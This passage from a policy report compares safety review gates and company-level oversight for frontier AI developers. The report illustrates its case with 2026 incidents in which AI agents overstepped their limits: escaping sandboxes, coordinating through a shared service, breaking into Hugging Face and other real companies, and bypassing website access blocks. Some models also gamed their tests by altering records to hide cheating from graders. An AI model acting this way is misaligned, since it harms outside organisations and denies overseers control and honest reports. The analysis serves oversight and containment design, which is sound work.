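OpenAI's three-stage account of 18 November supports separate reviews, because each stage relies on different protections. During research, the company is less certain of a model's alignment and depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. When staff and customers connect the model to more systems, alignment and the controls built into those systems matter more. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

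The first of the three stages already includes training, so a rule that requires a review before the next stage takes effect only when a model leaves research. The September guidelines add a check before RL runs, but neither rule includes one before pretraining.

An older OpenAI policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), attaches some duties to training, but they depend on what the model can do. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. But a developer may discover the level only when training is well advanced. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security reports that a significant number of jobs were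 still waiting later that month for engineers to move them to better-protected systems. A review before training would have forced OpenAI to decide whether to build those systems in advance, in case the model reached the Critical level.

These thresholds are also specific to one company. If developers each decide what counts as Critical, they may train similar models under very different safeguards. In September, OpenAI called for international standards that would give countries shared definitions of good evidence and a minimum level of rigour for technical safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* adds that the company wants the discussion to include open and closed models. Shared definitions would make it easier for a regulator to refuse a training run, because it could cite a rule that applied to every developer.

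Amodei's November proposal would legally require risk assessments and let the government block internal deployment, a check that comes after training. This would give an outsider the veto that OpenAI's guidelines leave with its managers. But it would not by itself have stopped the September escape, because that model was still in training. A country could combine the two approaches by having a regulator decide whether to approve RL runs, using the kind of evidence OpenAI describes, and then decide again before internal deployment.

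### Systems that nobody should build

Requiring companies to pass a safety review implies that a good enough safety case could exist. But some people believe that companies should not build certain systems at all, a view reflected in Congress by a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Only a control on development can enforce such a rule, because by internal deployment the company has already built the system.

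OpenAI supports a safety condition on one kind of AI development, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people directing the work. In its September post, quoted by Business Today, the company says this is not happening today and that companies should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI says the decision to go ahead should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks. It fears that AI could otherwise advance faster than people can understand or supervise.

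The line is easier to write into law than a ban on "superintelligence", because it concerns how a company works, and an inspector can ask who chose the experiments and who approved the results. But it is still vague. If people set the goals and AI systems do everything else, the process isn't fully autonomous, yet they may have little idea what is going on. A company could also approach the line gradually, without any single run that appeared to cross it.

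Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its guardrails. thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit, and notes that some commentators expect it to conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. If the case succeeded, the court would in effect require one company to get approval. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

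People also disagree about how much harm a training run may risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, says RL should go ahead only with a guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the company's problem. thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if it were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but he would not accept unlimited risk. thezvi's position seems more workable, since no engineer can guarantee that a connected system will never fail. But a regulator would still have to decide whether the worst outcome of a particular run has a limit, which is the hardest thing to judge before the run.

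### Judging a model that does not exist

The main objection to reviewing safety before training is that the reviewer has no finished model to test, so the approval may rest on guesses. A confident refusal would be just as hard to justify as a confident approval. And if the model later turned out to be dangerous, the company could cite the regulator's approval as evidence that it had acted responsibly.

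The objection is strongest for pretraining. Before an RL run, reviewers can test the starting model to learn something about how it already behaves, and they can look for ways to exploit the environment it will be trained in. The result of the run remains uncertain, but OpenAI's decision to gather evidence from smaller runs before its largest one shows that a company can learn more without taking the whole risk at once.

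A regulator could also approve training conditionally instead of approving the whole run. It might authorise training up to the first scheduled checkpoint and require the developer to pause if tests showed abilities above the forecast. It would then be approving a plan for testing what the model can do, along with safeguards strong enough for the period before those tests. Buhl and colleagues already accept that a safety case can cover development, which they define to include designing, training and fine-tuning a system.

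Such conditions depend on good tests. If the developer tests for biological and hacking abilities but not for the model's skill at deceiving its monitors, training can continue past the point where it should have stopped. The model may also recognise the tests. Frequent pauses for testing would slow the run, but with fewer pauses a new ability could go unnoticed for longer. A regulator would have to choose how often to pause with little evidence about how fast abilities appear.

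Before pretraining, a reviewer can mainly assess the security of the data centre, how large a step the run is from earlier ones, and the developer's competence. These are worth checking, and poor security alone would justify a refusal. But a company planning three similar runs in the same data centre would submit nearly the same evidence three times, and a regulator might learn more by inspecting the company regularly than by approving each run.

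## The case for overseeing companies instead of approving each model

Between launches, companies make many decisions that affect the safety of a frontier model. They change who may use a model, what it can access and which alarms alert staff at night. A regulator that only approves new models would not review these changes. Supporters of company-level oversight therefore want the government to supervise the developer as an organisation. Some of them also think a power to approve models would be dangerous in itself.

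### Ball's objection to a licensing body

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and is now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, he gives two reasons for rejecting a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

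Ball gives two reasons against having a single agency approve each model. The first is that a drug regulator examines a product with a limited set of uses, whereas the same AI model may write software, plan an experiment and run a company's accounts. Ball struggles to imagine how one body could deal with all the resulting risks. The second is that the agency would have too much power. It would decide who may sell a technology that much of the economy depends on, and both the AI industry and its opponents would press it to decide their way. He calls this "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

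Ball says Mythos showed that a hands-off approach to AI is unlikely to work, and he proposes three things in place of a licence. Congress would turn the transparency rules of California and New York into a national standard for the gravest risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also pay CAISI, the government's testing centre, to examine frontier models for threats to national security. A network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, would inspect the largest developers to check that their claims about safeguards are true.

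Ball had worked out parts of this plan earlier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies set safety standards for developers. The government would license these bodies and review their licences periodically but, according to the summary in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, would otherwise restrict them very little. Ball's draft federal law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require developers that spend above a certain amount on research to disclose how they test for and reduce the worst risks. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing law.

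A licensing body would only have to judge whether a model might cause one of a few kinds of catastrophe, not everything the model can do, which weakens the objection about scope. Ball's own list of serious risks is short. A network of specialists could still cover that list better than one agency, but somebody has to build it. Khan points out in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster to set up than a new private industry.

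The objection about power is harder to answer, but its critics can reply that the government already has this power and uses it without clear rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it doesn't specify. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 under export controls was a public example. A statute with written criteria and a right of appeal might leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

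### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on distrust of regulators. It compares drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can rarely do anything to make it more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. The United States therefore approves drugs one at a time but regulates many financial firms as institutions. A hosted AI model is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on filters, monitoring and software that the developer can change at any time.

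Several of their examples would escape a model-by-model review altogether:

- A developer guards a valuable training method badly, and a foreign state steals it and builds its own model.
- A developer fails to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems.
- A developer quietly abolishes the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures.
- A developer has one model that is a very capable agent but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker model that knows a good deal about them. Each might pass a review, but together they could be dangerous.

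Ball and Ramakrishnan also think regulators will struggle to say which models need approval. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. If a law instead covered any model with a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid it by not looking for such abilities.

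Their alternative is to cover any developer that spends more than, for illustration, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. At regular intervals, the developer would disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies found in models it was training, storing or using, and explain how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to make its systems much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

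This is an advantage, but it comes largely from asking for disclosure rather than permission. If the developer needed permission for a "major" decision, its lawyers would argue about what counts as major, much as they would argue about what counts as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge two other difficulties. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, though courts know how to deal with that trick in banking and labour law. More seriously, if dangerous abilities became cheap, small developers could build dangerous models without being covered, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this.

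Company-level regulation can be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range that starts with disclosure and goes on to compulsory risk officers and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option is to regulate AI companies like nuclear plants, with licences and continuous inspection. They don't choose a point on this range, and they say they might disagree with each other about it.

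### What a one-off review would miss

Suppose a developer passes a review in March. In April it lets the approved model edit training data, in May its engineers silence an alarm that goes off too often, and in June its head of security leaves and nobody replaces her. The next model isn't due for review until September. Three forms of continuous oversight could reveal these problems sooner.

**Scheduled risk reports** describe a company's overall exposure to risk at a given date, whereas a system card covers one model at its launch. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, introduced them in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped a pledge to pause development. The legislative framework published with Amodei's June essay would require them by law. In the example, the company would have to explain in a report due in July why the model's wider permissions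 are acceptable.

But the company writes the report, so it might leave out the silenced alarm or not know about it. Outside reviewers offer some protection. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before its staff received broader access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has been examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

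**Recurring audits** compare a company's claims with its practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote, argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading developers. Illinois has made audits a legal duty, and California has legislated on auditors. In the example, an auditor could ask for a list of alarms, trigger a sample of them and discover that one no longer works. If the auditor came back a year later, they would also learn whether the repair had lasted. However, a company usually knows when the auditor is coming and can tidy up first.

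**Embedded evaluators** can learn about problems without waiting for a report or a visit. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. In the example, an evaluator might hear about the alarm within days from an engineer who was annoyed by it. Evaluators can also see near misses, which rarely get into a safety case, and notice whether people take more risks as a launch approaches.

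CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

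Anthropic also requires the evaluators to have the expertise to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR employees who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

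The arrangement has gaps. The evaluator can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture, and Anthropic chose its own evaluator. METR had wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose what evaluators were not allowed to see. Anthropic, like Amodei, bases its approach on bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services, but his point about staffing is fair. Six people can't watch thousands of employees and far more AI agents, so they have to choose what to examine.

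### Whether gates protect the largest companies

An approval requirement may also reduce competition. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, it would take 2 per cent of a $1 billion annual research budget but 0.1 per cent of a $20 billion one. Delay may also hurt a challenger more, because established companies already have approved models on sale while it waits. The established companies will probably help to write the tests too, since they have most of the experts.

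Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, raised this suspicion on 15 September 2026. Days earlier, Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

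Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he was most suspicious of the combination of the two requests. He didn't discuss review gates, but he has defended a related principle in competition policy. In a speech published by the FTC (2025), he preferred acting against proven harm to the "costly dragnet effect" of rules made in advance. That approach suits overcharging, which a court can stop and punish, better than it suits a catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he also said competition among model developers looked healthy, and that he worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he is right, a badly designed gate could damage healthy competition among developers.

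Supporters of gates usually answer that the rules would exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer burdens on developers behind the frontier. An exemption protects start-ups, but not a company that has just crossed the threshold and is trying to catch up with the leaders. Company-level oversight has the same problem to a lesser degree. A growing company that reached the $1 billion line would have to pay to host auditors and write risk reports, but it could launch its product while the auditors worked.

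### Robinson on culture

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. He resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He objects that OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his view that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. The approach has worked for ordinary software, where a mistake is usually reversible. Robinson thinks it will fail with autonomous agents, and cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a kill switch did not stop an agent.

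According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, Robinson says that new rules and laws will not be enough. At every review stage, a careless company can produce a thorough document, particularly if one team writes the safety case and another, under pressure to launch, runs the model. Robinson wrote the safety reports, so he was well placed to know how far they can differ from the daily work.

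He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where redundant systems keep a single fault or human error from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

Robinson's argument supports continuous oversight more than a single review, because an evaluator who spends months in a company's office can learn more about its culture than a reviewer reading a safety case, though observing the culture doesn't change it. His other demand is closer to an approval requirement. He says that before companies build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Someone would have to decide when that science was good enough, and a company with the culture he describes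 would be a poor judge.

### Oversight with a power to stop

Supporters of gates object that all of these methods leave the decision to the developer. METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic, and Anthropic can proceed anyway. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because bank examiners work for authorities that can give a bank orders. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that over two years each of the three leading developers abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. As of the paper's publication in 2026, ARI had found no law or proposal requiring that a developer's safety practices be adequate for the risks.

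Developers sometimes pause voluntarily. Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a company can also choose not to wait, and will find waiting hardest when a competitor is about to overtake it.

A government could let its inspectors halt a company at any time without requiring approval for each model. But the government would then bear the burden of proof, as it does in Anthropic's draft bill, and the model would keep running while officials gathered evidence. If approval were required, the model would be on hold until officials granted it. Since evidence about frontier models is often unclear, this difference would decide many cases.

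Oversight of companies and approval of models can be combined, and nuclear plants already have both kinds of regulation. Amodei's November plan combines them, with embedded evaluators alongside risk assessments and a government veto. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies would also have to complete an assessment before training. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum.

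AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes another combination, in which assessors continually estimate the risk a company is creating and the law sets a limit. Its example is a limit of 1 per cent per month on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). That would add up to about 11 per cent over a year, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a safe level. The advantage is that a company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a safer but less efficient training method, and could move faster when its safety case was strong. AI Futures Project concedes that such estimates are subjective, which makes the scheme less robust. Two competent assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a company near the limit would prefer the more optimistic assessor.

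If a regulator both oversaw companies and approved each model, embedded evaluators could make approvals faster and make it harder for a company to mislead the regulator, because they would already know whether the company's monitoring worked as described. But their evidence could then block a product worth billions, so the company would have more reason to choose lenient evaluators or restrict what they see. A regulator that relied on them would therefore need to appoint them itself and set their access by law.

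## Which harms occur before which gate

Most of the break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 happened while the model was taking a hacking test. Training had already made these models dangerous, and two of them were research prototypes that nobody planned to release. A review before public release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins. A review before internal deployment might also have come too late, because developers run such tests partly to gather evidence for deployment decisions.

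### Hugging Face and the warnings in training

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) places the July break-in during internal testing. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. One model was a prototype that a few staff used for research, and it did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of their abilities.

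The trouble began two months earlier, in training:

- **8 May:** an agent (a model working with tools) gets a training task that it can't complete without the internet, which its sandbox blocks. It attacks an internal service that supplies software packages, but fails to get out.
- **12–13 May:** agents in other training tasks start leaving notes for one another on that service.
- **26 May:** by this date, agents have reached the internet through a flaw in the service. An OpenAI team notices some of the notes and the forbidden access at about the same time.
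- **26–27 June:** in a hacking test, agents take administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
- **4–5 July:** the agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI finds the intrusion and takes the service offline.
- **7 July:** after two days of repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests.
- **8–13 July:** agents find another flaw, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, where they expect to find the answers to the test. They gain administrator access to parts of its live systems and copy private code.
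- **19–20 July:** a new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the break-in, which Hugging Face has already made public.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour during six days of work at OpenAI. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents involved between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, so the account of what happened in May comes mainly from the company.

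Several safeguards were missing. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared one login to the package service, which let them pass messages and files to each other. An agent could also reach the internet through the service once it had found a flaw there. Many of the test tasks may also have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

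A review before the RL run would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in. The shared login was part of the design, so a reviewer could have objected to it without knowing of any software flaw. The flaws were harder to find because nobody had reported them, but a reviewer could still have asked what would happen if an agent took over the package service. The answer would have shown how much depended on it.

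Even so, a single approval in April would have come before all the warnings. An approval that lapsed whenever a model tried to leave its sandbox would have been more useful, because it would have required a second review in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Stopping in May might also have produced a better-behaved model. The prototype trained during the weeks when agents had the improvised message board and a way to reach the internet. OpenAI found that the model probed forbidden infrastructure more often over the course of one of the training runs behind the prototype, and sometimes earned a reward for it. By July, the prototype had probably learned some of the behaviour it showed in the test.

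Whether a gate before internal deployment would have helped depends on how the law defined internal deployment. A few researchers were already using the prototype. If that counted, the developer would have needed approval before they started, and a reviewer might have asked about the events of May. If the gate applied only to wider use by staff, the prototype might never have reached it.

A release gate would not have applied to the prototype. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a release reviewer would have tested the product with its safeguards. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but a reviewer who saw them might reasonably have approved the product, and the review would not have prevented the break-in.

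### The tests run by Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. All four occurred during hacking tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before release, in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Each model had to break into a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

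- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
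- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

The tests lacked simple safeguards. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before they began, nobody watched the logs as they ran, and the instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

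In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It has since changed its view, and now says the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. If an open connection were the whole problem, checking the test environment would have been enough. But a reckless tendency stays with the model when staff and customers start to use it, so reviewers at later gates need to look for it too.

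A training gate would have caught the open connection only if the approval covered tests by outside companies, since a reviewer inspecting Anthropic's own training systems would have had no reason to inspect Irregular's. Reviews before internal deployment and release would have come after the damage, but a reviewer who read the test records would have learned that Opus 4.7 had knowingly attacked a real company. In fact, the January incident came to light only in August, and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

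Anthropic says the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a release reviewer who knew about the incidents might therefore have approved the product despite being alarmed by the underlying model.

Meta had a similar incident with the same testing company. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites reports that Irregular failed to block internet access and that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, then used a security flaw to break into another organisation. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the model was in a sandbox meant to isolate it, and that Meta released it in July. If the test came before that launch, as such tests usually do, reviewers deciding on the release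 could have learned from the break-in but not prevented it.

The Irregular cases suggest inspecting testing companies, a check that none of the three gates would normally include. Two developers hired the same testing company, and both had tests with an open connection. A regulator that inspected the company once might have prevented five incidents at the two developers.

### Why tests fall between the gates

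OpenAI and Anthropic made the same omission in their monitoring and security work, paying most attention to the stages before and after testing. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 tightening the security of its training systems and the monitoring of its internal agents. It wrote in August that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

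A law with gates before training and before internal deployment could leave the same gap. The first reviewer would approve the training run, the developer would train the model and test it with access to tools, and the second reviewer would then ask for the results. If the model broke out during the test, the second reviewer would learn of the attack only after it had happened.

Hacking tests are also more dangerous than much ordinary use, because the developer removes the safeguards and tells the model to attack something. Anthropic notes that such tests favour models that persist and find creative ways round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A regulator that required more testing before release could therefore increase the danger before release, unless it also controlled how developers ran the tests.

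The problem also arises when a government runs the tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during hacking tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, in one case reusing a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

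One remedy is a separate gate before any test that gives a capable model tools, like the licence that a reactor needs for low-power tests. Anthropic's new requirements for outside testers show what a reviewer could check:

1. The sandbox has no internet connection by default, and somebody verifies this before every test.
2. The model first tries to find weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
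3. The tasks have a solution, so that the model has less reason to look for one elsewhere.
4. The instructions state what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the model can find out that the second statement is false.
5. A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and the test ends if the model goes beyond its limits.

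Checking the connection would probably have prevented all four Anthropic incidents and Meta's. The Hugging Face incident would have been harder to prevent because OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Asking the prototype to attack its own sandbox might have revealed those flaws first, but that is itself a hacking test, and its safety would depend on a second sandbox. Removing the impossible tasks would have given the agents less reason to look for a way out, though some would still have tried to cheat.

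This kind of gate would be narrower than a full review before internal deployment. The reviewer would only have to decide whether this environment could contain the model during this test, not whether the model was safe to use.

### The training run of 20 September

The September escape happened during RL training, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the details from OpenAI's report. The agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for another route, found the gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most of which contained clues from the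 task.

The direct harm was slight because, according to OpenAI, the agent asked for help and did not break into anyone's systems. But two safeguards failed. The filter had a gap, and the training run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Only a training gate comes early enough to prevent an incident like this, but the incident also shows how such a gate could fail. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run. The company says it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An outside reviewer who only read the safety case might have accepted both assumptions. The reviewer would have had to test them by attacking the network and by setting off an alert to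 see how long the run took to stop. The second test takes little effort and would probably have revealed the confusion about who or what was supposed to stop the run.

OpenAI also says that its reward system correctly penalised the behaviour. But reinforcement learning scores an attempt after the model has made it, so a penalty can make later escapes less likely but can't prevent the one being penalised. Containment is therefore still necessary during training, even with good rewards.

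### The Medicare portal and other gaps in the record

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent got around repeated blocks, and Australian officials said it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. An obvious missing safeguard was a rule that made the agent stop or ask a person after the website refused it access.

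Which gate might have prevented this depends on who gave the agent its task. If the task was part of training or a test, a reviewer before the RL run could have asked why an agent in training could reach a live government website. If an employee set the task, a reviewer before internal deployment could have tested how the agent responded to a refusal. If a customer set it, the same test would have belonged in the review before public release. "Research task" could describe any of these cases, so the incident is evidence that agents ignore access controls, but it doesn't support any particular gate. Governments that require incident reports should ask the developer to name the stage at which the incident occurred.

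None of the incidents above clearly happened while staff were using a model for ordinary work. The nearest case is the long-running model that OpenAI had to withdraw temporarily from its staff. Internal use may be safer than testing, but the public is also less likely to hear about incidents that happen during it. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in and said so, but if a model damages only its developer's own systems, outsiders may never find out.

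### Harms that these incidents do not show

Theft of weights becomes possible during pretraining, so the later gates come too late to rule it out. None of the incidents above was a theft, but in early April Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights. Mythos Preview was already in RL training in February, so the company made some of these improvements when it already had valuable weights that could be stolen. A gate before pretraining could have required them before training began.

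Weak containment may also make theft easier. On 19 July, a different OpenAI research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, used keys left behind by earlier agents to regain control of the package service. It then obtained tokens linked to the system where OpenAI stores its secrets. A human intruder with the same access would have been well placed to look for model weights.

The evidence that a model might secretly sabotage its developer's research is indirect. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from automated graders, but it saw little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model attacked its developer's infrastructure and tampered with its own reward system. Anthropic's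 public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

Given these results, a reviewer can inspect the training tasks before an RL run. When Anthropic stopped changes to its tasks for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the task sets in use. Some were broken and others rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. Repairing the tasks makes sabotage less likely but does not rule it out, so the last chance to prevent it is before the model starts work on important research.

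METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI speeds up its own development, but not evidence of harm from the speed-up. The most likely early harm is that developers build faster than they can check their work. Anthropic saw something like this in the spring, when its teams produced training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, though it does not say how much Claude contributed to that pace. Limiting the size of each new pretraining run would help, but the most reliable point of control is before the developer uses the model to develop its successor, because the successor may already be in training by public release.

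A review before public release comes early enough to address misuse by customers, although a review before internal deployment may already find that a model is good at hacking. The safeguards on the finished product still need testing. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Limited access for partners should also count as release, because Anthropic gives some hacking testers and early partners models with reduced safeguards, and a dishonest employee at one of those partners could misuse a model before the public has access to it.

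Nobody can recall published weights, and withdrawing a model can be slow even inside one company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models involved. It then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI controlled all the computers the models ran on, it took nine days from the discovery of the incident to find them all and shut them down.

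In the table below, "earliest gate" means the first gate at which a reviewer would have something specific to examine. Refusing to train a model would prevent every harm that could follow, but a reviewer would rarely have good grounds to refuse that early. The table omits the Medicare case because its stage is unclear.

| Harm | Earliest gate that could catch it | Latest gate at which refusal still prevents it | How firm the evidence is |
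|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Before pretraining | Before pretraining | Moderate: developers acknowledge the exposure, but none of these incidents was a theft |
| Escape during a training run | Before the RL run | Before the RL run | Firm: OpenAI described escapes in May and September |
| Attack on outsiders during a test | Before the RL run | Before the RL run, unless tests have their own gate | Firm: three developers confirmed incidents |
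| Unauthorised actions during staff use | Before the RL run | Before internal deployment | Limited: one developer's account of one model |
| Hidden sabotage of research | Before the RL run | Before internal deployment | Weak: cheating and altered records, but no confirmed sabotage |
| AI speeding up its own development | Before pretraining | Before internal deployment | Moderate for the speed-up, weak for harm from it |
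| Misuse by customers | Before internal deployment | Before public release, including limited access | Firm that testers can defeat safeguards, less firm on the scale of harm |
| Irreversible release of weights | Before public release | Before public release | Firm that nobody can recall the copies; the damage depends on the model |

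## What evidence exists at each gate

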